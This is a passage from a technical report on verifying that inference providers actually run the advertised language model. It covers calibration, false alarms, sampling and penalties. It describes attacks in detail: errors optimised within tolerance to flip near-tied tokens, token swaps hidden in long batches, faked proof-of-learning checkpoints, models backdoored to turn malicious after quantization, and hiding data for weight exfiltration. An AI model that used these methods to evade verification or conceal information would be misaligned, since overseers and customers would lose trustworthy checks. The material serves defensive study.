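The cap leaves the rise from quantization unchanged but removes most of the variation, so the verifier needs only about a fifth as many tokens to detect quantization. It needs twice as many to detect the bug. Karvonen and colleagues found experimentally that a suitable cap could reduce the number of tokens by more than a factor of five. For rare bugs, they recommend a higher cap, set at the 99.999th percentile of honest scores.

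Clipping probably also explains how the pooled test separates an fp8 cache from an honest A100 when both have an average score of 0.02. A larger share of the A100's average comes from rare, very large scores, which a cap reduces the most. The fp8 cache also produces nearly four times as many filtered tokens, each of which counts as much as a score at the cap.

For rare bugs, the verifier can instead ignore the small scores. Karvonen and colleagues set every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest scores to zero and averaged what remained. This method detected the top-2 bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 1.0 from 10,000 tokens, despite the pooled hardware.

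The filtered tokens may explain why, because this statistic keeps all of them. With the bug, about 31 of every 10,000 tokens are filtered tokens, compared with at most 12 in the honest vLLM runs. A temperature of 1.1 produces about 40, so the statistic should detect that too, although the published test covers only the bug.

They also tried a score that grows roughly with the square of the gap, which gives large gaps more weight without discarding small ones. This improved detection modestly at most, mainly for bugs. They advise running several simple detectors at once, each suited to a different kind of fault. The false alarms then add up, since five detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each could together reject up to 5% of honest batches. To keep the total at 1%, the verifier has to set each threshold so that it rejects fewer honest batches.

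### Using a known change as the limit

Collecting honest runs on many GPUs and engines is expensive. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the verifier instead keep one reference set-up and change it slightly, for instance by quantizing the KV cache to fp8 or raising the temperature to 1.1. The scores from the altered set-up become the limit. Any provider with higher scores fails, whatever the cause, so the verifier doesn't have to list every acceptable set-up.

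The limit is easy to explain to both sides, but it lets the provider make any change that stays within it. If the limit is the deviation caused by an fp8 cache, a provider can quantize its cache to fp8 and still pass. For Llama 3.1 8B, this allows far more deviation than an honest provider's hardware would cause.

The limit can also be too strict. In the table for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a temperature of 1.1 gives an average score that rounds to zero, so an honest provider with one A100, which averages 0.02, would fail. The verifier therefore still has to test the set-ups it expects honest providers to use. It can reduce the guesswork by measuring the effects of several changes. For an audit of public services, Karvonen and colleagues measured the unaltered model and three altered versions (fp8 weights, an fp8 KV cache and 4-bit weights), then saw which of the four each provider most resembled.

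The tolerance can also be based on how much error affects the model's usefulness. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a paper on detecting hardware faults in matrix multiplication, describes earlier work that does this. One system tolerates errors until the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rises by 0.3 or its accuracy falls by 0.5%.

That work concerned integer arithmetic, in which correct hardware never triggers the check, so the designer can choose any tolerance. With floating-point numbers, a tolerance below the noise of correct hardware causes false alarms. A tolerance based on quality would also test only whether the answers got noticeably worse, while most verifiers want to know whether the provider ran the model it advertised. A provider could quantize the model and still pass if the answers stayed about as good.

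### What a clean record proves

Yao and colleagues ran their whole procedure on 1,000 honest inputs and found no false alarms. This shows, at 95% confidence, only that the false positive rate is below about 0.3%, because at a rate of 0.3% the chance of 1,000 runs without a false alarm is (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A service that makes 10,000 checks a day could therefore still raise about 30 false alarms daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, or about one false alarm a day, the verifier would need about 30,000 runs without a false alarm.

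This calculation assumes that the tester fixed the threshold before the runs. It doesn't apply to TOPLOC's clean record, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds from the same runs.

A check that divides an answer into parts has more chances to fail. A 2,000-token answer has 63 TOPLOC proofs. If each fails by mistake with a probability of 0.1%, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

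1 − 0.999⁶³ ≈ 6.1%.

To keep the false rejection rate for the whole answer at 1%, the rate per proof would have to be about 0.016%. Alternatively, the verifier could reject an answer only when at least two proofs fail. If each proof from an honest provider fails independently 0.1% of the time, this rule would reject only about 0.2% of honest answers.

The proofs from one answer are not independent, because they share a prompt, a GPU and a set of kernels, and every token draws on the KV cache that earlier tokens filled. A rounding error in a cached value therefore affects many later tokens. Ong and colleagues measured this effect in 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and found that the mantissa differences grew with the token's position.

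Suppose that 99% of honest answers never fail a proof, while in the remaining 1%, the unstable answers, each proof fails with a probability of 10%. The average failure rate per proof is still 0.1%, but the failures are concentrated in one answer out of 100, so only about 1% of answers contain a failed proof, not 6.1%. An unstable answer has about six failed proofs on average, so it nearly always has at least two. The rule that rejects an answer only if at least two proofs fail therefore still rejects about 1% of honest answers, five times the rate calculated for independent failures.

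Dependence also reduces the evidence in a calibration. In their hardware tests, Ong and colleagues recorded 17 sets of activations for each of 400 prompts, or 6,800 in total. Because sets from the same prompt are not independent, a test with no failures can only show that fewer than about 0.75% of answers fail. If all 6,800 sets were independent checks against a limit fixed in advance, the same result would put the failure rate per proof below about 0.04%.

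The same problem affects averages over tokens. The batches in the Token-DiFR tests mixed tokens from many answers, while a live check might use 20 complete answers of 500 tokens. If the scores within an answer have a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of the average is 1 + 499 × 0.01 ≈ 6 times what it would be for independent tokens. The standard deviation is then about 2.4 times as large, so a threshold calibrated on shuffled tokens would reject too many honest batches. Calibrating on complete answers avoids this.

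### What breaks a calibration

A calibration covers the hardware, software and prompts that the verifier tested, and all of these change. A new GPU, kernel or library can move honest results outside the old thresholds and cause disputes between honest parties. Yao and colleagues call the work of keeping up with these changes "calibration churn", and suggest approving specific families of configurations and calibrating each one. When a harmless new difference appears, the parties would settle the dispute and then update the thresholds. The evidence for the update should come from trusted machines, because otherwise a provider could present its own quantization as a new source of noise.

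Cankaya found that some CUDA upgrades leave the results unchanged, so not every update requires a new calibration. A verifier can rerun a fixed set of prompts after each driver or library update, on the same GPU and with the same batch sizes. If the results match bit for bit across the shapes and batch sizes the service uses, the old thresholds probably still apply. Otherwise, the verifier has to measure the noise again.

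A tolerance calibrated on short texts may be too narrow for longer ones, which is easy to miss because the software stays the same. The tests of Token-DiFR and TOPLOC on different GPUs used answers of at most 512 tokens. In the longer test by Ong and colleagues, mantissa differences grew moderately over about 2,000 tokens, but reasoning models often write many times that many. A verifier could calibrate a separate tolerance for each of several length ranges, which would also avoid applying the wide tolerance for long texts to short ones.

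The choice of prompts also matters. Karvonen and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both took theirs from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues with everyday questions, creative writing and tasks such as summarizing. Source code or long legal documents might produce different noise. A random sample of ordinary prompts would also contain few of the unstable ones that a hostile customer could send. For example, a prompt could make large values nearly cancel early in the computation, and the resulting error would spread through the rest of the answer.

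Ong and colleagues suggest that the verifier may need to predict from its own computation how unstable an answer is, then set a tolerance for that answer. For instance, it could replay the answer with two different attention kernels and widen the tolerance where the two results disagree. This would double the computation needed for the check. It would also let a dishonest provider deviate most on prompts with unstable answers, so the verifier would have to limit how far the tolerance can widen.

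## How much deliberate manipulation fits inside the tolerance

Calibration measures how much honest runs differ from one another. A dishonest provider can choose its errors, and deliberately chosen errors do far more damage than honest errors of the same size. The temperature retuning that hid 4-bit weights from the cross-entropy test was a simple case, in which the provider adjusted one setting until the average looked like that of an honest run.

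The gap between two tokens' logits is a weighted sum of the entries in the last hidden state. Suppose there are 4,096 entries, all the weights have the same size, and every entry is wrong by the same small amount. If the errors have random signs, most of them cancel, and the gap typically changes by √4,096, or 64, times the effect of a single error. A provider that chooses every sign to favour one token can change the gap by 4,096 times that effect, which is 64 times as much as the random errors do. A check that measures only the sizes of the errors gives the same result in both cases.

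TOPLOC's mantissa differences and TAO's percentiles both ignore signs. VeriLLM calculates the mean signed difference, but the chosen errors would pass that test too if about half the weights were negative, because the errors would average out to zero.

### Attacks on proof-of-learning

The clearest precedent is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to show that they did the work of training a model. The developer saves the model's weights at regular checkpoints and records the data and settings it used. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and accepts if the resulting weights are within a distance δ of the saved ones. The tolerance δ allows for GPU noise. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that faking such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

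Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* how someone who had stolen a finished model could fake its training history. The thief invents checkpoints less than δ apart, then alters the training data slightly until a training step hardly moves the weights. When the verifier reruns training from one invented checkpoint, the weights barely change, so they end up within δ of the next checkpoint.

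Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with loose settings. In one of the original experiments, the verifier compared weights only every 100 steps and let them differ by 10%. When Fang and colleagues cut both numbers by a factor of ten, the attack failed. But they also found a cheaper attack that works with any fixed δ, because the thief can simply claim to have trained with a learning rate close to zero. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

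Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.1 and the stolen model lies at a distance of 10 from a random starting point. The thief places 1,000 checkpoints on the straight line between them, each 0.01 from the next. When the verifier repeats the training from any checkpoint, the tiny learning rate leaves the weights almost unchanged. The result is about 0.01 from the next checkpoint, which is within the tolerance, so the check passes. The thief never trains anything, and making each fake checkpoint takes less computation than running the model once. Lowering δ doesn't prevent this, because the thief can use more checkpoints, and it causes honest developers to start failing the check.

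A second attack exploited the fact that the verifier, to save time, repeated only the five largest updates in each pass through the data. Fang and colleagues computed five large, genuine updates per pass and faked the rest, so the verifier always checked only the genuine ones.

Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. In the example, the claimed update is 0.01 and the verifier's is almost zero, so a tolerance equal to the smaller of the two would reject the claimed update. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop others. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists attack-resistant proof-of-learning as unsolved.

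### What carries over to inference

The attacks on training verification worked because the person being checked supplied almost everything the verifier used, including the data, the learning rate and the starting point of each check. In inference, the customer supplies the prompt and the reference configuration fixes the weights and settings, so the provider has no equivalent of a learning rate to set to zero.

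A proof-of-learning verifier starts each check from a checkpoint that the developer claims, so errors within the tolerance can add up without limit over many checks. A verifier that replays an answer computes every hidden state from the text, so errors in the provider's earlier activations don't affect the result. But it takes the provider's tokens as given, so a provider can write the text with a cheaper model and still produce a valid fingerprint.

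TAO is closer to proof-of-learning. At the end of a dispute, it checks a single operator, using inputs that the provider computed. A provider could therefore add a small error within the tolerance at every operator and hope that the errors together change the answer.

### An attack on every operator at once

Yao and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knows the model, the input and all the limits. The attacker can add errors to every operator's output and tries to make a particular wrong token overtake the predicted one. It calculates how each error would affect the margin (the gap between the two tokens' logits), then adjusts all the errors slightly to narrow it. It trims any errors that break a limit and repeats the process until the target token overtakes the predicted one or progress stops.

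The attacker trims each error separately to meet the theoretical limits, but sorts the errors by size first to meet the measured thresholds, because those thresholds are percentiles. Suppose four errors are 6, 1, 20 and 3, and the measured thresholds from smallest to largest are 2, 4, 8 and 10. Sorted, the errors are 1, 3, 6 and 20, so the attacker only has to reduce the 20 to 10.

For each input, Yao and colleagues divided the possible targets into five groups, according to how far each one trailed the predicted token, and picked one at random from each group. They made 1,250 attempts per model under the measured thresholds and 2,500 under the theoretical limits. The table shows the results for the group closest to the predicted token. (For BERT-large, a text classifier, the targets are categories instead of tokens.)

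| Limit on each operator | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-8B: margin closed in failed attempts | BERT-large: success | BERT-large: margin closed in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0.77 (4%) | 0% | 0.02 (0.3%) |
| Measured thresholds × 3 | 0% | 2.05 (11%) | 0% | 0.06 (0.8%) |
| Probabilistic limits | 2.4% | 7.31 (40%) | 0% | 0.71 (9%) |
| Worst-case limits | 12.6% | 18.9 (98%) | 58.6% | 8.34 (94%) |

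Across all five groups, the attack succeeded under the worst-case limits in 9% of attempts on Qwen3-8B and 31% on BERT-large. It never succeeded on ResNet-152, an image classifier, under any of the limits.

These numbers support using measured thresholds rather than theoretical limits. The success rate alone also understates the attacker's power. Under the worst-case limits, failed attempts on Qwen3-8B closed 98% of the margin, moving the target token from more than 19 logits behind the leading token to about 0.4. At temperature 1, the model would then sample the target about two-thirds as often as the leading token.

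The row for tripled thresholds is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues describe it as a loosening of their thresholds, but the thresholds TAO uses in practice already include a safety factor of 3, and the paper uses the same symbol for both factors. This row may therefore show the tolerance of a real deployment. If so, an attacker can move the margin by about 2 logits in normal operation, and nobody has tested a looser tolerance.

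The 1,250 failed attempts used only 250 different inputs, so even at face value they leave open, at 95% confidence, that up to about 1.2% of inputs are vulnerable to this attack. A better optimiser might also find errors that this one missed.

### Tokens that are nearly tied

The choice of targets matters more than the number of attempts. In the closest group, a shift of 0.77 logits closed 4.2% of the margin on Qwen3-8B, so the average starting margin was about 0.77/0.042, or 18 logits. The runner-up token is often much closer than that. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so if the groups were equally large, the closest one contained about 30,000. The chance that any of the 250 random picks from this group was the runner-up for its input is below 1%.

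An attacker who can shift the margin by 0.8 can wait for a position where two sensible tokens are less than 0.8 apart and switch them, without having to force an absurd token. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions with a margin below x is between 0.06x and 0.17x, for small x and the models they tested. If this also holds for Qwen3-8B, the attacker could change the token at between 5% and 14% of positions, or 50 to 140 in an answer of 1,000 tokens. With a shift of 2, the share would be between 12% and 34%, although the formula may not be accurate at margins that large.

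At these positions, the leading token is at most about 2.2 times as likely as the runner-up. The attacker therefore can't reverse an answer that the model is much more likely to give than any other, but it can choose between answers with similar probabilities, such as which of two similar products to recommend. Changing one word early in a long answer can also change everything after it, just as a single rounding difference made the answers about Richard Feynman's birthplace diverge.

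This is an inference from published averages. Yao and colleagues did not report attacks on runner-up tokens, and no later study appears to have tried them. The true shift could be smaller than 0.8 for near-ties. Two words that fit equally well in a sentence may have similar output weights, so an error in the hidden state would move both logits together. There is some support for this in the results, where the average shift was 0.77 in the closest group and 0.87 in the most distant one. Even if the shift were half as large, 25 to 70 positions in every 1,000 tokens would still be open to manipulation.

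To make a shift of 0.8 logits harmless, the rule for near-ties that Yao and colleagues propose would have to treat all tokens within at least 0.8 logits of the top token as tied and pick one by a fixed method. At 5–14% of positions, an honest provider might then have to return a token only half as likely as the top one.

The attack also exposes a weakness in how TAO settles disputes. Results for the same operator on different GPUs typically differ by one to ten millionths, so a shift of 0.8 in the final margin is tens of thousands of times larger than ordinary noise. A verifier that reruns the whole model would notice it and open a dispute. But the search would end at one operator, and the committee would judge only that operator's error, which is small enough to pass the thresholds. Under the published rules, the verifier would apparently lose the dispute and its deposit, even though it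 was right about the answer. A separate limit on the final logits would prevent this, but the committee would then have to run the whole model.

All these tests used fp32. According to Cooper and colleagues, noise in bf16 is about 10,000 times larger than in fp32. The theoretical fp32 limits for the language models are only 100 to 1,000 times the measured errors, so thresholds measured in bf16 would probably be wider than these limits, which the attacker already beat. The attacker's success rate is therefore unlikely to stay at 0% for a model served in bf16.

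Yao and colleagues also argue that a targeted attack costs the provider far more than the fee for the request. This would deter a provider that cheats to save money, but not one paid by an advertiser to change a recommendation, or one that profits when a customer's trading software acts on a false answer.

### A few changed tokens in a long batch

A provider can manipulate output checked by Token-DiFR without using an optimiser. It can run the right model, replace a token it dislikes and let the model continue from there. The verifier replays the provider's text, including the replacement, so the later tokens match as usual. Only the replaced token has an unusual score, and the check averages that score with thousands of others.

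Suppose the replaced token has a gap of 3. In a batch of 5,000 tokens, it raises the average score by 3/5,000, or 0.0006. For comparison, an fp8 KV cache raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.01, and 4-bit weights raised it by 0.04. Clipping makes the replacement even harder to detect. If the verifier caps each token's score at 0.15, the replacement raises the average by only 0.00003, and even a completely implausible token would raise it no more.

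Karvonen and colleagues designed the average to detect faults that affect every answer. A rough calculation shows how many deliberate changes could go undetected. For Llama, about 1% of honest tokens differ from the verifier's choice, or 50 in a batch of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 7. If a test counted mismatches and rejected 1% of honest batches, its limit would be about 67. The provider could then replace about 16 tokens and still pass roughly half the time, which is enough to insert a false name or a web address. A test that also used the sizes of the gaps would leave less room.

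A verifier that accepts several types of hardware gives a provider much more room to manipulate output. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99.9% of tokens matched when provider and verifier both used an H200, but only 97% matched when the provider used a single A100. If the verifier sets its limit for the A100, it has to accept up to about 178 mismatches in 5,000 tokens. A provider with an H200 produces about five by accident, so it can deliberately replace about 170 more and still pass.

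Statistics that focus on large gaps reduce this freedom. One version, described earlier, ignores all scores below the 99.99th percentile of honest scores. An honest batch of 5,000 tokens has on average 0.5 scores above that level, and 39% of such batches have at least one, so a single high score doesn't prove that the provider replaced a token. Only about 0.2% of honest batches have four or more. A verifier could therefore reject any batch with at least four, which would limit the provider to a few large changes per batch.

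Rejecting single tokens is harder. To keep false alarms at 1% of batches, the verifier could reject only about two in every million honest tokens, and it would need about 1.5 million honest tokens to establish a gap limit that meets this rate with 95% confidence. The limit could also be too high to be useful. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single A100, one honest token in 1,000 has a gap above 4, so the limit would have to be higher than 4, and a token with a gap of 3 would pass.

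Fingerprints of activations don't help here, because the right model's activations would match the changed text.

### Fine-tuned models and hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on a few subjects and leave it almost normal on everything else. If the changed behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, the verifier has to check about 3,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. That answer also has to be detectable on its own, because averaging it with the others would hide the difference.

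The changed weights will also shift the activations slightly on ordinary prompts. Whether the shift exceeds the tolerance depends on how much training the provider did, and Ong and colleagues left this question open for TOPLOC. Methods that examine only text have already failed to distinguish some closely related models. For example, API-TAIL did not detect that a provider was using the previous release of the advertised model.

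*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (ICML 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its models turn malicious only after quantization. This is possible because a 4-bit format has only 16 values, so many different weights round to the same number. If the values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3.

The study used three small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Phi-2 and StarCoderBase-1B, and two 4-bit formats. Each altered model had learned to refuse harmless requests, insert particular content into answers, or write insecure code. The verifier could query the served model but did not see its weights.

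With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit models too, because it measures the total difference from the reference, whether that difference comes from lower precision or altered weights. Widening the tolerance until honest 4-bit models passed would also have let malicious ones deviate further from the reference without being flagged.

Using a clean reference in the same 4-bit format removed the first cause, and the test then classified every model correctly. If the study covered every combination of model, format and malicious behavior, it tested 18 malicious models. Catching all 18 would show, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate for attacks of this kind is above about 85%. An attacker who knew about the test might also train a model to stay closer to the clean one.

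The result depends on the reference weights being free of the hidden behaviour. If the developer's official weights already contain it, a provider that quantizes and serves them honestly will match a 4-bit copy of those weights. The verifier would correctly confirm that the provider ran the advertised model, but customers would still receive harmful answers.

### Providers that adapt to the check

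Most published tests use providers that cheat without trying to fool the verifier. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can adapt a weaker model to pass audits based on the style of its answers. Those audits don't replay the model, so the result doesn't directly apply to TOPLOC or Token-DiFR, which do. But it does show that a low error rate against substitute models that weren't adapted to pass an audit is weak evidence that the audit would catch a provider that knows how it works.

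For records of activations, *TensorCommitments* tests its own scheme against tailored attacks and reports up to 48% better robustness than the best earlier method that needs a GPU for the verifier. The provider commits to its activations before the verifier asks about the layers that matter most for the output, so the provider can't prepare only the parts that will be checked, the trick that defeated the shortcut in proof-of-learning. The scheme's guarantee against wrong outputs is statistical and depends on which layers the verifier picks.

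A provider can also use the freedom inside a tolerance to hide information in its answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that verification could reduce the hidden information to less than 0.5% on one model, which would slow the theft of a model's weights more than 200-fold but not stop it. Cankaya proposes exact replay partly to remove this remaining freedom.

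## Running the checks on a live service

A verifier can replay an answer using prefill, which is often three to five times as fast as decode, so replaying every answer would take a fifth to a third of the provider's computing power. Most verifiers will therefore check a random sample. This is enough to reveal widespread cheating if the provider can't predict which answers will be checked. Some honestly computed answers will also fail the check.

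### How many answers to check

Let p be the share of answers that the provider alters and q the probability that a check catches an altered answer. Then N random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − pq)ᴺ.

If the provider alters 1% of its answers and a check catches 95% of those, 300 checks have about a 94% chance of catching at least one. The total number of answers doesn't matter, as with the sampling of Cankaya's records. For a 95% chance, the verifier needs roughly 3/(pq) checks. The last column of the table gives the average number of alarms that the same number of checks would raise for an honest provider, at a false positive rate of 1%.

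| Answers altered | Altered answers that a check catches | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | False alarms from an honest provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 31 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 95% | 314 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 3,152 | 32 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 | 30 |

The last row is an example from Guo, Qu and colleagues' (2026) paper on *IMMACULATE*, a system for auditing commercial models. They argue that a very weak check is enough when the provider cheats often, but their example assumes no false positives. About 3,000 checks would catch only three altered answers on average, and with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same number of checks on an honest provider would produce about three false alarms.

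At a false positive rate of about 5%, the 72 queries in the example from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* would also produce three or four false alarms for an honest provider.

The formula assumes that a check can test a single answer, as activation checks can. Token-DiFR usually tests thousands of tokens together, which weakens the signal from an occasional altered answer. The formula also assumes that the verifier samples from all the traffic. If a provider switches to a cheaper model only at busy hours, checks run only at quiet hours will miss it, however many there are.

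### What to do about an alarm

An honest provider has a 95% chance of triggering at least one alarm in 300 checks, so a verifier that dropped providers after a single alarm would soon drop all of them. The provider that alters 1% of its answers triggers about six alarms on average, and about half of these are false alarms on answers it computed correctly.

Telling the two providers apart by counting alarms takes many checks. If the verifier rejected any provider with eight or more alarms in 300 checks, it would reject about 1% of honest providers but fewer than a quarter of the dishonest ones. Catching 95% of the dishonest ones at the same false positive rate would take roughly 2,500 checks.

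A second check of each flagged answer works much better. Suppose it also catches 95% of altered answers and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones, and that its errors are independent of the first check's. An honest provider then has a 3% chance of failing both checks on at least one of 300 answers, while the verifier still catches the dishonest provider 93% of the time. Because only three to six answers in 300 need the second check, it can use far more computation than the first.

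Running the same program again on the same machine will usually give the same numbers, so the errors won't be independent. The repeat has to remove a source of noise. The verifier can match the provider's GPU type, number of GPUs and software versions, or replay the answer exactly if the provider has recorded its batch sizes. It should first confirm that both sides started from the same tokens, including any date in the prompt template.

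If the repeat is also inconclusive, the verifier can draw more answers from the same provider. Singh suggests doing this for operators on LOGIC's network with borderline results, and keeping a record of each operator's results over time. At 300 checks a day, the honest provider in the example would trigger about 90 alarms in a month, and the dishonest one would trigger clearly more, about 175. But this comparison is only reliable if the calibration is, because an honest provider whose hardware has a true false positive rate of 2% would trigger about 180 alarms and be indistinguishable from the dishonest one.

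A confirmed alarm doesn't show that the provider acted deliberately. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized models that don't work in public registries, and a provider could download and serve one without knowing about the fault. The verifier can report the discrepancy and ask for an explanation before it imposes a penalty or opens a formal dispute like TAO's.

### Choosing the sample after the provider commits

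A provider that recognizes an audit can run the right model for that request and a cheaper one for everybody else. The auditors in Guo and colleagues' scheme therefore pose as ordinary users, and the guarantee depends on the provider being unable to tell the two apart. Sending requests at temperature 0, or the same prompt ten times, would reveal an auditor. Using real customers' requests would avoid this problem, but the customers would have to let the verifier read them.

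The verifier should choose its sample only after the provider has committed to its records. The provider first answers the customers, then sends the verifier a cryptographic hash of the prompts, answers, seeds and fingerprints. The verifier then requests a random sample of those records. It confirms that they match the hash, replays the answers and, as in VeriLLM, compares the resulting numbers directly with the recorded ones, within a tolerance.

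Without this commitment, a provider could generate every answer with a cheaper model and compute fingerprints with the right model only for the answers that the verifier requests. Suppose an answer from the cheaper model costs 40% as much as one from the right model, and a prefill pass with the right model costs 25% as much. If the verifier checks one answer in 1,000, the provider rarely needs the extra pass and saves about 60% per answer. If the provider has to commit to a fingerprint for every answer, it needs the extra pass every time and saves only 35%.

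The provider could also leave its altered answers out of the record. To prevent this, each customer could receive a hash with their answer and check that it appears in the record. The verifier would then know that it was sampling from all the answers the provider sent.

Guo and colleagues use commitments to audit models whose weights are secret. The company publishes a commitment to its full-precision model and, during inference, commits to the logits for every token. For each answer the auditor picks, the company proves cryptographically how far those logits are from those the full-precision model would give for the same tokens. The auditor learns the distances but not the weights. Guo and colleagues report that throughput falls by less than 1%, because only a small sample of answers needs a proof.

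The scheme from Guo and colleagues also covers overbilling. Some companies charge for reasoning tokens that they hide, so customers can't count them. Guo and colleagues consider only providers that cheat for profit on at least 10% of requests, so their guarantee doesn't cover a provider that changes a few important answers.

### How large the penalty has to be

A large company that gets caught cheating may lose its customers, which could be enough to deter it. An anonymous provider in an open network has less to lose and may be able to rejoin under another name. TAO therefore requires providers to put down a deposit and deducts a penalty from it if they lose a dispute.

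Yao and colleagues calculate how large the penalty S must be. Let R be the fee for a request, C the cost of computing it honestly and C′ the cost of using a cheaper model. The provider pays the penalty with probability d if it cheats and with probability ε if it is honest. Its average profit is then

honest: R − C − εS

cheating: R − C′ − dS.

Honesty is more profitable when

S > (C − C′)/(d − ε).

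In words, the penalty must exceed the saving from cheating divided by the difference between the detection probability and the false positive rate. The detection probability is low because TAO checks only some requests. Yao and colleagues use 5% as a representative value, which requires checking about one request in 20.

If a request costs 1 unit to serve honestly, cheating saves 0.6 units, and the checks detect cheating with probability 0.05, the penalty must be more than 12 times the cost of the request to make cheating unprofitable. This assumes no false positives. A false positive rate of 0.003 raises the minimum to about 12.8 times.

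| False positive rate | Smallest sufficient penalty | Average loss of an honest provider per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 12.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.04 | 60 | 2.4 |

As the false positive rate approaches the detection probability, the penalty needed to deter cheating grows without limit. When the two are equal, honest and dishonest providers lose their deposits equally often, so no penalty can make honesty more profitable.

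The formula applies the false positive rate to every request, including unchecked ones. If 0.003 is instead the false positive rate of a single check, and only 5% of requests are checked, the honest provider pays the penalty on 0.015% of requests. The smallest sufficient penalty is then about 12.04. An operator should know which of the two rates it has measured.

The saving in the formula covers only computing costs. If someone pays the provider to change one recommendation, and the payment is 100 times the cost of a request, the penalty would have to exceed about 2,130 at a false positive rate of 0.003. Yao and colleagues don't set penalties for such targeted attacks.

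### Who pays for checks and false alarms

At a false positive rate of 1%, false alarms cost an honest provider 0.15 per request, which adds 15% to the cost of the computation. Providers will stay only if their fees cover this loss, so customers end up paying for false alarms through higher prices. Honest providers with unusual hardware may have more false alarms than their competitors and leave.

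A second check before any penalty moves part of this cost to the verifier, who has to run a few extra replays. If errors are independent, as assumed above, the second check reduces a false positive rate of 1% to 0.01%. This is usually worthwhile, since a false alarm would otherwise make an honest provider lose 15 times the cost of the request.

In TAO, customers also pay for the random audits through a service fee. Checking 5% of requests adds around 5% to the computation, whereas always running the model on two or three machines doubles or triples it. Anyone else may challenge a result at their own expense. A successful challenger receives a share of the penalty, while one who challenges an honest result usually loses a deposit. The risk of losing the deposit discourages frivolous challenges, but a challenger with a badly calibrated tolerance also loses money on false alarms.

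Voluntary challengers can't replace the random audits. Yao and colleagues set the reward so that a challenge is profitable when the provider has cheated, but a challenger has to rerun the model to find out. Suppose rerunning the model costs 1 and a successful challenger receives half of a penalty of 12.8. The challenger breaks even only if about 16% of the results it checks are false, not counting the cost of the dispute. If nearly all providers are honest, checking loses money, and the voluntary checks would stop.

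### Checking volunteers' machines in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in a large training run that year. The run used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and training favoured the attempts that succeeded. Outside contributors generated the attempts, called rollouts, on their own GPUs, and a trusted cluster used the rollouts to update the model. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster, so it was not feasible to check the rollouts by regenerating them all.

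Each contributor's machine built TOPLOC proofs while it generated text, which slowed generation by about 1%, and then uploaded a file of rollouts. Trusted validators checked a random part of the submitted data by prefill, typically within a minute. In the run with shorter answers, enough verified rollouts for the next training step were ready about 22 minutes after the contributors received the new weights. A training step also took about 22 minutes, so the checks caused little delay.

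TOPLOC can't tell which model generated a text, so the validators also checked the probability that the right model gave to each chosen token. Most of these probabilities are close to 1 if the right model generated the text, but a second cluster appears near 0 if a smaller model did. This is a sensible test for a much weaker model, but a 4-bit copy of the right model would be harder to detect, because the tokens it chooses are only slightly less likely on average.

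Other checks addressed cheating unrelated to arithmetic. A contributor could save work by stopping early, so every answer had to either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. Contributors also couldn't choose easy problems, because each machine received problems selected by a seed calculated from its address, the training step and the number of files already submitted.

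If a file failed, its contributor lost a deposit and had to leave the run. This penalty is severe, since the rule can reject an honest answer when random sampling picks an end token with a probability of, say, 5%. Jaghouar and colleagues did protect contributors from one innocent mistake, using the wrong weights. Each machine compared a hash of its downloaded weights with the hash from the training cluster and discarded the weights if the hashes differed.

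The run also gave some evidence of how much numerical noise matters in practice. The trainer needed the log-probability of every token, but vLLM's values were too numerically unstable for training, so the training cluster recalculated them.

### A spot check of five commercial services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. The table compares the services' Token-DiFR scores with those of the researchers' own bf16 and quantized versions.

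| Service | Closest match among the test versions |
|---|---|
| Groq | between bf16 and an fp8 KV cache |
| SiliconFlow | fp8 weights, as advertised |
| Cerebras | further from the bf16 reference |
| DeepInfra | further from the bf16 reference |
| Hyperbolic | further from the bf16 reference |

The scores for the last three services don't show that those services ran a worse model. Karvonen and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with a different system prompt. This probably explains much of the difference, but they didn't measure how much. Replaying those answers with the older template would show whether the scores fall. They give no comparable explanation for Hyperbolic.

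The answers needed to audit one service this way cost a dollar or two, based on the usual price of a few dollars per million tokens given by Karvonen and colleagues. But the result applies only to how the service handled temperature-0 requests in the month of the audit.

### Moonshot's tests for vendors

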